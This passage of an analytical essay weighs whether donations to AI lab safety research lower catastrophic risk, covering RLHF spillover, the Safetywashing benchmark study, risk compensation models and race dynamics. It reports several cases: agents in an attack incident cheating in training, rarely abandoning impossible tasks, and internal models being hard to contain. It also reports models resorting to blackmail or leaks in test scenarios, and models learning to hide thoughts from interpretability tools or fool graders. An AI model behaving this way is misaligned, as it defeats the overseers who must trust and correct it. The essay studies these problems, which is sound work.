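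The follow-up to the Hugging Face incident gives more recent evidence. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual safeguards reduced attacks a hundredfold, and that its automatic system for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. The company was testing its own safeguards after it knew what had gone wrong, but hindsight alone is unlikely to explain an effect that large.

The same investigation showed that training can also make models behave worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that the training had reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with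 one another.

In August, OpenAI promised to train models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. If that works, it will be a good example of safety research using a failure to improve a product. But it would fix a problem OpenAI already knows about, and the company warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Honest agents are also worth more to customers, who don't want to pay for a program that pretends to have fixed a bug. A company might therefore train its models not to cheat even if none of its employees worried about human extinction. Good behaviour in the product is weak evidence about how an unreleased model would behave with fewer safeguards. Companies can clearly make their models behave much better when they try, but it is harder to say how much of that effort comes from safety teams.

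### Outside grades and inside doubts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public documents and research. Five of the companies also completed a survey from the institute.

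The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous levels of capability. Across the industry, grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning companies' plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. The panel gave credit for research on interpretability and on monitoring models' reasoning, but thought these methods wouldn't contain a sufficiently capable system.

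Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the AI industry, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Relying on public documents also favours a company that writes a lot about safety over one that quietly does more. The weakened commitments are the more useful finding, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Four competitors all loosened the same kind of promise, and competition is a better explanation for this than the failings of any one safety team. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, also blames competition for changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, though she notes that the two companies have sometimes tested each other's models before release.

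In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

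OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. If either company does so before an accident, that would be better evidence of a safety team's influence than anything that has happened so far. But a model isn't safe just because the company keeps it internal, as Anthropic pointed out; the model that attacked Hugging Face was internal.

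### Why public cases are a biased sample

There is strong evidence that safety teams produce knowledge, and fairly good evidence that they help improve products. There is much less evidence that they stop dangerous decisions before something goes wrong. This could be because they rarely do, or because outsiders rarely hear about it when they do.

Suppose safety staff object to 100 decisions and the company changes 60 of them. If the public hears about 5% of the changed decisions and 50% of the others, it will learn of 3 successes and 20 failures. The team would appear to succeed 13% of the time, although its actual rate is 60%.

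Some of a safety team's successes seem likely to go unseen. A company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous, and employees don't resign in protest when managers take their advice. Managers may also avoid proposing bad decisions because they know the safety team would object.

But failures can stay hidden too. When the Superalignment team broke up, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company or even revealed that this rule existed. Altman said he hadn't known about the rule and was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change the paperwork. Still, most people would hesitate to risk that much money. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

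If such pressure meant that only 5% of the failures became public, people would hear of 3 successes and 2 failures, which is the correct ratio. If even fewer came out, the team would look more successful than it was. Companies also like to publicise decisions that make them look responsible. The visible record is biased, but nobody can be sure in which direction, so a donor shouldn't assume that the truth is much better than the headlines.

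The record is especially uneven between labs. OpenAI looks worst partly because its former employees talk to journalists and it published a detailed account of its worst incident. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Google DeepMind's relative silence is therefore weak evidence that its safety team is doing well.

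METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A donor could ask a lab for a similar record of how often its safety staff recommended a delay or a change in the past year and what the company did each time, and ask whether an outside evaluator could check it. The lab could answer without revealing technical secrets. If it refused, the donor would have no good way of knowing whether the safety team could stop the company from doing anything.

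## Does safety research make AI systems more capable?

Companies adopt safety research most readily when it also improves their products. But more useful models bring in more revenue, much of which funds more powerful models. Safety research can also directly make models better at difficult tasks. Both effects are forms of capability spillover, the K in the formula for a gift's net effect.

The main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI did much to develop it, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

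### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more common. Someone first has to write a rule for calculating the reward. This is easy for a video game that keeps score, but very hard for a task like "give a helpful answer". If the rule is bad, the program may learn to earn rewards without doing what people wanted.

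Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the rule with human judgement. A person watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, each a second or two long, and chose the better clip. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by scoring what happened in each clip. If clip A's scores add up to a and clip B's add up to b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is:

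P(A) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

Researchers trained a reward model to fit human choices, while a simulated robot learned to earn high scores from it. About an hour of feedback could teach the robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a hand-written rule.

The researchers did this work partly because they thought that telling AI systems what people actually want would help prevent misalignment. They also hoped it would extend machine learning to many new tasks, so spillover from safety research to capabilities was possible from the start.

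*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its answers to train a reward model. This training made the model a much better product and more truthful. People preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even the answers of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3's. On tasks where the model should use only the text it was given, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%.

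### Did RLHF speed up the race?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way. Two months after its release, Christiano defended his part in the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, also need many of the same parts. He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF before long. He also thought that if it had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and spending and progress would then have jumped more suddenly.

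Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. A 0.3% speedup over those four years would bring powerful AI forward by a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was much greater. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He pointed out that in the year and a half or more after GPT-3, the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT's impact came more from its free, convenient chat interface and better underlying models. He also thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT,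 would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was comparing his $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted an increase of 2% to 5% on that definition. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building general AI. If RLHF accounts for half of the effect, it brought powerful AI forward by somewhere between a few days and two months.

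Habryka's case depends on RLHF having been hard to replace, both as a technique and as an idea. The evidence on the technique is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred their RLHF model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so prompting alone closed some of the gap. OpenAI had also released two versions of GPT-3, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that the two might also have had different training data. Habryka's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its early users. He thought it showed what happens to a product without RLHF, but he was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained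 it.

The 2017 paper followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Even without it, it seems unlikely that the whole industry would have missed the idea for many years.

This only partly helps Christiano, because if someone else would soon have developed RLHF, they would soon have brought about its safety benefits too. One commenter argued that the work was therefore neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but his defence then works only if early RLHF helped safety researchers more than it helped everyone else. RLHF did make later safety experiments possible, but nobody has shown that they were worth a speedup of several weeks.

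Christiano also conceded that the argument for harm was stronger for safety-motivated people helping to train language models at all than for their work on RLHF. If he is right, donors who look only at a grant's research topic would miss much of the spillover from putting talented people in a lab.

### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a more systematic way to separate safety from capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's result on it as its capabilities score.

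Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between two capabilities tests was 0.68, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of the results that Ren and colleagues reported:

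| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
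| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities. A company could raise those scores just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They warn that researchers applying for grants also have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work.

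Small choices in a benchmark can greatly affect how closely it correlates with capabilities. RMS calibration error measures whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, another common measure, is meant to test much the same thing but also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with capabilities was 0.96.

### What the correlations can't show

The study compared different models, so it doesn't show whether a piece of safety research makes one model, or the whole field, more capable. More capable models avoid more misconceptions, but teaching a model to avoid misconceptions may not make it any better at mathematics.

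If the correlation is high, the problem is likely to shrink as models improve, so a donor has less reason to pay for work on it. If the correlation is low or negative, ordinary progress won't fix the problem. Work on it is then more valuable, though it could still make models more capable.

RLHF illustrates how standard tests can miss spillover from safety research to capabilities. It helped create ChatGPT, one of the most successful consumer products in history. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's results on several standard tests, though mixing in some of the original training mostly prevented this. One of those tests, HellaSwag, is among the 12 that Ren and colleagues used for their capabilities score. Someone who had checked RLHF for spillover using only such tests, shortly before ChatGPT's release, might have concluded that it made models slightly less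 capable.

Follow-up studies support the warning about labels but suggest that the overall pattern is less consistent. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capabilities than to other benchmarks with the same label, although the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. For example, one popular bias test tells a model that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get this wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Accuracy scores on this test were more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

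In tests of AI agents, more capable models were not consistently safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured whether models would use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more academic knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding them). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they increased the sample from 21 models to 40. An apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their very high correlations are probably real, but the exact sizes of the weaker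 ones are not very reliable.

Even the safety benchmarks that don't track capabilities may not all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the Safetywashing data and found that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks barely correlated with one another, so a lab could do well on one and badly on another.

### Which kinds of safety research spill over most?

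Of all safety research, training models to do what people want has most clearly made them more capable, because following instructions is most of what customers pay for. Some supporters use this as a selling point. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that investors should welcome alignment techniques because they can give a company a competitive edge. Donors who want AI to slow down should find that edge worrying.

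Some researchers deliberately accept this spillover. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* defends speeding up the capabilities that would make AI systems better at alignment research, and claims that the harm from faster progress is small compared with the benefit. One of its examples is making it harder for models to fool the AI systems that grade them. That would help safety researchers, but a company also needs reliable graders to train better coding agents. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety, because capabilities researchers get clearer feedback on whether something has worked. Its author spent about a week on the forecast and has little confidence in the model behind it. But if it is even roughly right, general-purpose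 research tools will help capabilities research first.

Interpretability research could speed up capabilities if engineers use their understanding of a model to train it better. Investors seem to think it has commercial value. The interpretability company Goodfire recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a plan to guide training by understanding what a model is learning, and reports fewer made-up answers as an early result. The funding and the early result are evidence that people might buy such a product, but they don't yet show a large jump in capabilities.

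If a lab penalises a model whenever an interpretability tool detects a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the tool can't detect. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises this concern about Goodfire's plan, but says it may not apply because the company chooses what the model learns instead of penalising thoughts afterwards. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on such training because nobody yet knows how badly it damages the tools. The research could answer that, but if it also produced a technique that improved products, labs might use the technique before anyone knew whether their audits still worked.

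Engineers can use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its creators hoped researchers would use it to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It has since become a standard measure of capability, and Wang and colleagues use it as one. A test of whether a model can hack a server could also become a measure of capability, since a company selling security software wants models with that skill too. But a test only measures a skill, and frontier labs already have many tests, so one more probably doesn't speed them up much.

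Monitoring a model's actions seems less likely to advance capabilities. A monitor that watches for sabotage doesn't make the model smarter, and usually makes it slower or more expensive to run. The exceptions are when a lab uses the monitor's ratings as training rewards, or deploys agents more boldly because they are monitored.

Theoretical safety research probably has the least spillover into capabilities. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the view that much of the most important safety work needs only theory or old models such as GPT-2. If that view is correct, safety researchers can avoid most spillover, but they have little need to work at a frontier lab. The opposite view is that safety research needs the most advanced models, which would make some spillover hard to avoid. Neither view is very encouraging for a donor who wants to fund low-spillover research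 inside a lab.

### Ellen's case against safety work at labs

Remmelt Ellen, who had earlier asked effective altruists what their funding of labs had led to, goes further than warning about spillover. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, he gives four reasons to think that such work at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic does more harm than good:

- Safety researchers can't catch up. Other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, faster than anyone can find general ways to contain them.
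- Safety work helps capabilities. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models make them easier to sell, and findings about dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
- Competition changes what researchers do. Managers can move them to work they never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues can distort their judgement.
- The research makes the lab look responsible, which helps it to recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.

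A staff member at the careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that the charity disagreed, and that a job at a lab, even outside the safety team, could be the best step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turned down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety would take it. The lab would still get its good publicity, and fewer employees would be urging their colleagues to be careful. Ellen answered that this treats the choice as one person's decision, while a whole community could put pressure on the labs if it stopped recommending these jobs and said why. He added that he would rather see less talented people join the labs.

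Ellen's argument depends mostly on his first reason. If safety research at labs can't succeed, then even a little spillover makes it harmful. If it can succeed, we have to weigh the harms in his other reasons against the benefits, and he doesn't try to measure those harms. The research has had some real successes with today's models, but we can't tell from them whether it could be used to control much more powerful ones. His third reason is plausible too, but his example is a second-hand report, which he couldn't confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini.

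*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. It argues that safety work uses up computing power and causes delays, so careful labs may lose ground and investment to reckless ones. Ellen worries instead that safety work makes labs faster. Each concern may be valid for some research, but a critic can't raise both about the same project.

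### What a funder could ask for

A donor could ask the lab to test the same model with and without the new technique. Standard capabilities tests aren't enough, as RLHF shows, so the lab should also report whether users prefer the new version and whether it can do jobs that the old one couldn't.

If the applicants plan to use a safety benchmark to show that their work succeeded, the donor should ask how closely the benchmark tracks capabilities, as Ren and colleagues recommend. A better TruthfulQA score on next year's model would be poor evidence that the grant had achieved anything.

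For interpretability, the donor could ask the lab to keep some tools out of training so that it can still use them for audits. The donor and the lab should also agree before the work starts on what the lab will publish, since publishing shares the safety benefits with competitors but also any capabilities gains. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the evidence of a danger and the method for detecting it and hold back training details that mainly improve performance, though the lab could still use those details itself.

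Funders could also ask which product teams want the results. If several do, spillover and displacement are likely. Choosing research with little commercial value reduces both problems.

Displacement may be the bigger concern, even for a donor who worries only about speeding up capabilities. Suppose 90% of a gift replaces the lab's own safety spending, as seems likely for an ordinary grant, and the lab spends the freed money on capabilities. Only a tenth of the gift then pays for extra safety research. Even if safety research advanced capabilities as much per dollar as capabilities research does, which is very pessimistic, the freed money would do nine times as much to speed up the lab as the extra safety research would. A rare discovery like RLHF could reverse this, but nobody can identify such discoveries in advance. A donor who can get only one assurance from a lab should therefore ask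 for proof that the lab wouldn't have paid for the project itself.

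## Can more safety work lead a lab to take more risk?

A gift for safety research could raise the chance of a catastrophe, even if the lab wouldn't have funded the research itself and the research doesn't make models any more capable. The lab might treat the extra safety as a reason to take more risk, which is known as risk compensation.

The best-known study of risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. In the 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts and other safety features in new cars. Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, which largely cancelled the benefit. He found signs that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were.

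Later evidence is mixed. *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports especially strong evidence of a large effect in NASCAR racing, but many other studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or none. There must be some effect in extreme cases, since drivers would be more careful if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. The post suggests RLHF as a possible example in AI, since more reliable models may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

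### A lab that chooses its own risk

The post's model has a single lab, which releases an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe is:

p = e^(−C ÷ S)

Here C is how capable the system is and how widely the lab deploys it, not the harm from risk compensation, and S is the amount of safety work. More capability makes a catastrophe more likely, and more safety work makes it less likely.

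The lab's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, so its expected payoff is:

U = (C + k) × e^(−C ÷ S)

The constant k is how much the people at the lab prefer life without AI to a catastrophe. If k is positive, they would rather release nothing than cause a catastrophe.

Outsiders do all the safety work, and the lab then chooses C. This leaves displacement out of the model, because the lab has no safety spending to cut. A little more capability raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1 ÷ (C + k), and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1 ÷ S. The lab adds capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when:

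C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the lab releases nothing and p is 1. Otherwise, substituting the lab's choice into the first formula gives:

p = e^(−(1 − k ÷ S))

If k is 0, then p is e^(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does, because the lab turns all the extra safety into extra capability.

If k is 1, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With S at 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and p, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, is 0.61. If donors double S to 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and p falls to 0.47. Doubling S halves the proportion by which each small increase in C lowers p, so the lab raises C until C + k has doubled from 2 to 4. Since k is still 1, C has to triple. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely only if k is negative, which means the lab would prefer a catastrophe to life without AI.

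The lab's choice is reasonable by its own values. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because the better outcome if all goes well outweighs the greater danger. A donor who shared those values would be pleased with this result, but a donor whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe would have paid to make one more likely.

### Why enough safety work eventually helps

So far, the lab could always gain by making its system more capable. In reality, there is a limit to what it can build or profitably sell at any one time. Suppose that C can't go above 3, and that k is still 1:

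| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.83 |

As safety work increases, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls at first, then rises once the lab reaches its limit and can't turn more safety into more capability. But if safety work (S) starts at 2, it has to reach 6 before the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is back to 0.61. A small gift could therefore do harm even where a much larger one would do good.

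Aviation probably followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because an airline gains very little by flying recklessly. A racing driver can often gain a lot by going slightly faster, which may be why risk compensation looks so strong in NASCAR.

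The exact numbers depend on the formula for p, which is only an assumption. With another formula, p = 1 − C² ÷ S, a lab with k = 0 keeps p at two thirds instead of 0.37, but safety work still makes no difference to p. The result depends more on whether safety work helps most with very capable systems, as it does in both formulas. The cap on C is also too abrupt, since a real lab near its limit would probably still respond slightly to extra safety work.

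### Are labs holding back?

The model predicts strong risk compensation only if safety concerns make the lab hold back a lot. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that labs were showing "meaningful restraint" and thought they might never do so. In that case, safety work is simply good. The post's author agreed that labs showed little restraint in 2024, but thought this could well change once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

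Labs seem to be holding back more now, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models that many of their employees consider unsafe to release. A technique that made managers comfortable releasing one of these models could raise the overall risk even if it worked as intended. Extra safety work on models already on sale is more likely to help, because the lab has much less room to respond by taking more risk.

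The lab acts on how safe it thinks its system is, and it can be wrong. If the earlier lab with k = 1 and S = 2 wrongly believes that a new technique has doubled S, it chooses C = 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 0.61 to 0.22. If the technique had worked, the chance would have been 0.47. Safety research that the lab overrates is therefore more dangerous than research it knows has failed.

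Safety research can also make a lab more cautious by showing that its models are more dangerous than it thought. The commenter argued that much technical safety work helps companies reach similar views of the risk. This is valuable because the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead.

### What competition adds

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, model companies competing to build a risky technology. Each company can accept more risk for better performance, which helps it beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough lets a company offer the same performance at less risk, or better performance at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can push companies so far towards performance that the breakthrough brings no benefit.

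Companies can't respond to safety improvements by taking more risk if they are already at the "performance boundary", where improving performance further would be too expensive, so safety improvements there always reduce risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary, so a safety breakthrough may help most at those companies. More careful companies have held back on performance, and a small safety improvement may encourage them to stop holding back. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk, because this requires quite restrictive assumptions about the improvement and about how companies win.

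*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies a similar effect. In its model, three labs race through a period in which AI takes over AI research, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change their speed, the risk falls to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements in safety research, their response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that competing labs can respond quite strongly and still leave most of the benefit intact.

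Safety progress can even end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. With the paper's example profits and a constant disaster rate h during that time, the firms can keep pace with safety knowledge only if h is at least 1 − g. Racing at top speed is stable only if h is at most 2(1 − g), so faster safety progress can make racing unstable.

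Suppose g is 0.5 and h is 0.6, so the firms could end up either racing or keeping pace with safety. If safety knowledge starts to advance faster and g rises to 0.8, racing is no longer stable, because the firms lose so little speed by keeping pace that running ahead isn't worth the danger. But if g stays at 0.5 and safety researchers instead find a safeguard that halves h to 0.3, running ahead becomes less dangerous and racing is the only stable outcome.

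In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In this second model, a firm facing high risk wants to stop if its rival stops, while a firm facing low risk continues whatever its rival does. Safety work that makes the risk look low could therefore remove the firms' reason to make a deal.

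A gift to one lab can also change its position in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a subsidy that gives one developer cheaper computing power, which it can use for safety or performance. A large enough subsidy makes everyone safer, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. But a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. A donor to Anthropic is more likely to be in the second situation, since no philanthropist could give it a lead that large.

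### Do people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more each round. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, or the two shared it if they were tied.

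Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The researchers expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. This is some evidence against risk compensation, since players didn't choose Unsafe significantly more often when each Unsafe choice was a third less dangerous. The group with the 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, seemed to choose Unsafe more often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after the first round. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

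After these disappointing results, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind led players to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This increase was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind if anything lowered the odds of choosing it again.

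Running a lab is very different from playing for a small prize, and a reckless player in this game could destroy only their own company. But if labs, like the players, respond more to their rivals than to the danger of their own models, they won't take much more risk just because safety work has made those models less dangerous.

### Could preventing accidents remove useful warnings?

Safety work might also do harm by preventing the small accidents that would have made people more cautious. This worry became more pressing in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident showed how much one accident could change companies' behaviour. In this argument, society's concern about AI works like a thermostat. A visible accident frightens companies and governments, which then work harder on safety. Accidents become rarer, people worry less, and the effort drops again. A donor who prevents an accident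 may therefore only replace the effort that the accident would have prompted, and may also remove the best chance of a strong law or treaty before AI becomes much more dangerous.

The argument depends on how capable AI is. At first, AI systems can't take over the world even if nobody controls them, so people can survive accidents and learn from them. Later, systems could take over unless companies monitor and restrict them. Eventually, these controls stop working, and safety depends on whether the systems have acceptable goals. If we are still in the first period, researchers should perhaps develop controls now but have companies install them later. Training today's models to behave well would prevent accidents that could serve as warnings, and might do little to make much more powerful systems safe.

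To illustrate the possible size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose a project lowers the chance of a serious but survivable accident from 50% to 30%. Suppose also that such an accident would lead to strong regulation 20% of the time, and that this regulation would cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 6%. By preventing accidents, the project makes regulation 4 percentage points less likely, which adds 0.16 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. To be worthwhile, the project would have to reduce that risk by more than 0.16 points in other ways.

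But accidents also do harm directly. One big enough to produce a treaty might kill people or shut down hospitals. It could also turn into a catastrophe, since nobody knows exactly when AI will become able to take over. If 1% of the accidents in the example turned into catastrophes, preventing them would lower the risk by 0.2 points, more than the 0.16 points that weaker regulation would add.

Governments may not respond well, either. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face incident. As Gan describes it, the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. It's unclear how much the incident influenced the accord. A larger accident might produce a stronger response,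 or a hasty law that addresses the wrong problem.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses another model of a race and concludes that warnings alone won't stop companies from racing. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether that company or a rival caused it, so learning that the damage would be greater doesn't make the company more willing to let the rival go first. Making companies legally liable for the damage, or having them share the winner's profits, would give them a reason to wait. Warnings could still help by persuading governments to impose such rules.

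Safety teams also produce warnings. A lab without a good safety team might not notice until much later that a model is cheating or has reached the internet without permission. A donor who takes the thermostat argument seriously therefore has a good reason to fund tests and public incident reports, but only a weak reason to hope for accidents.

### When does safety work still lower the risk?

Whether more safety work leads a lab to take more risk depends mostly on what the lab would release without it. Suppose a lab can release either a modest model or a powerful one. The modest model is worth 10 to the lab if it is safe and has a 95% chance of being safe, so its expected value is 9.5. The powerful model is worth 12 if it is safe but has only a 75% chance of being safe, so its expected value is 9. The lab therefore releases the modest model and takes a 5% risk of catastrophe.

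Now suppose researchers raise the powerful model's chance of being safe to 85%. Its expected value rises to 10.2, so the lab releases it instead of the modest model, and the risk of catastrophe triples to 15%. Making the modest model safer would have reduced the risk.

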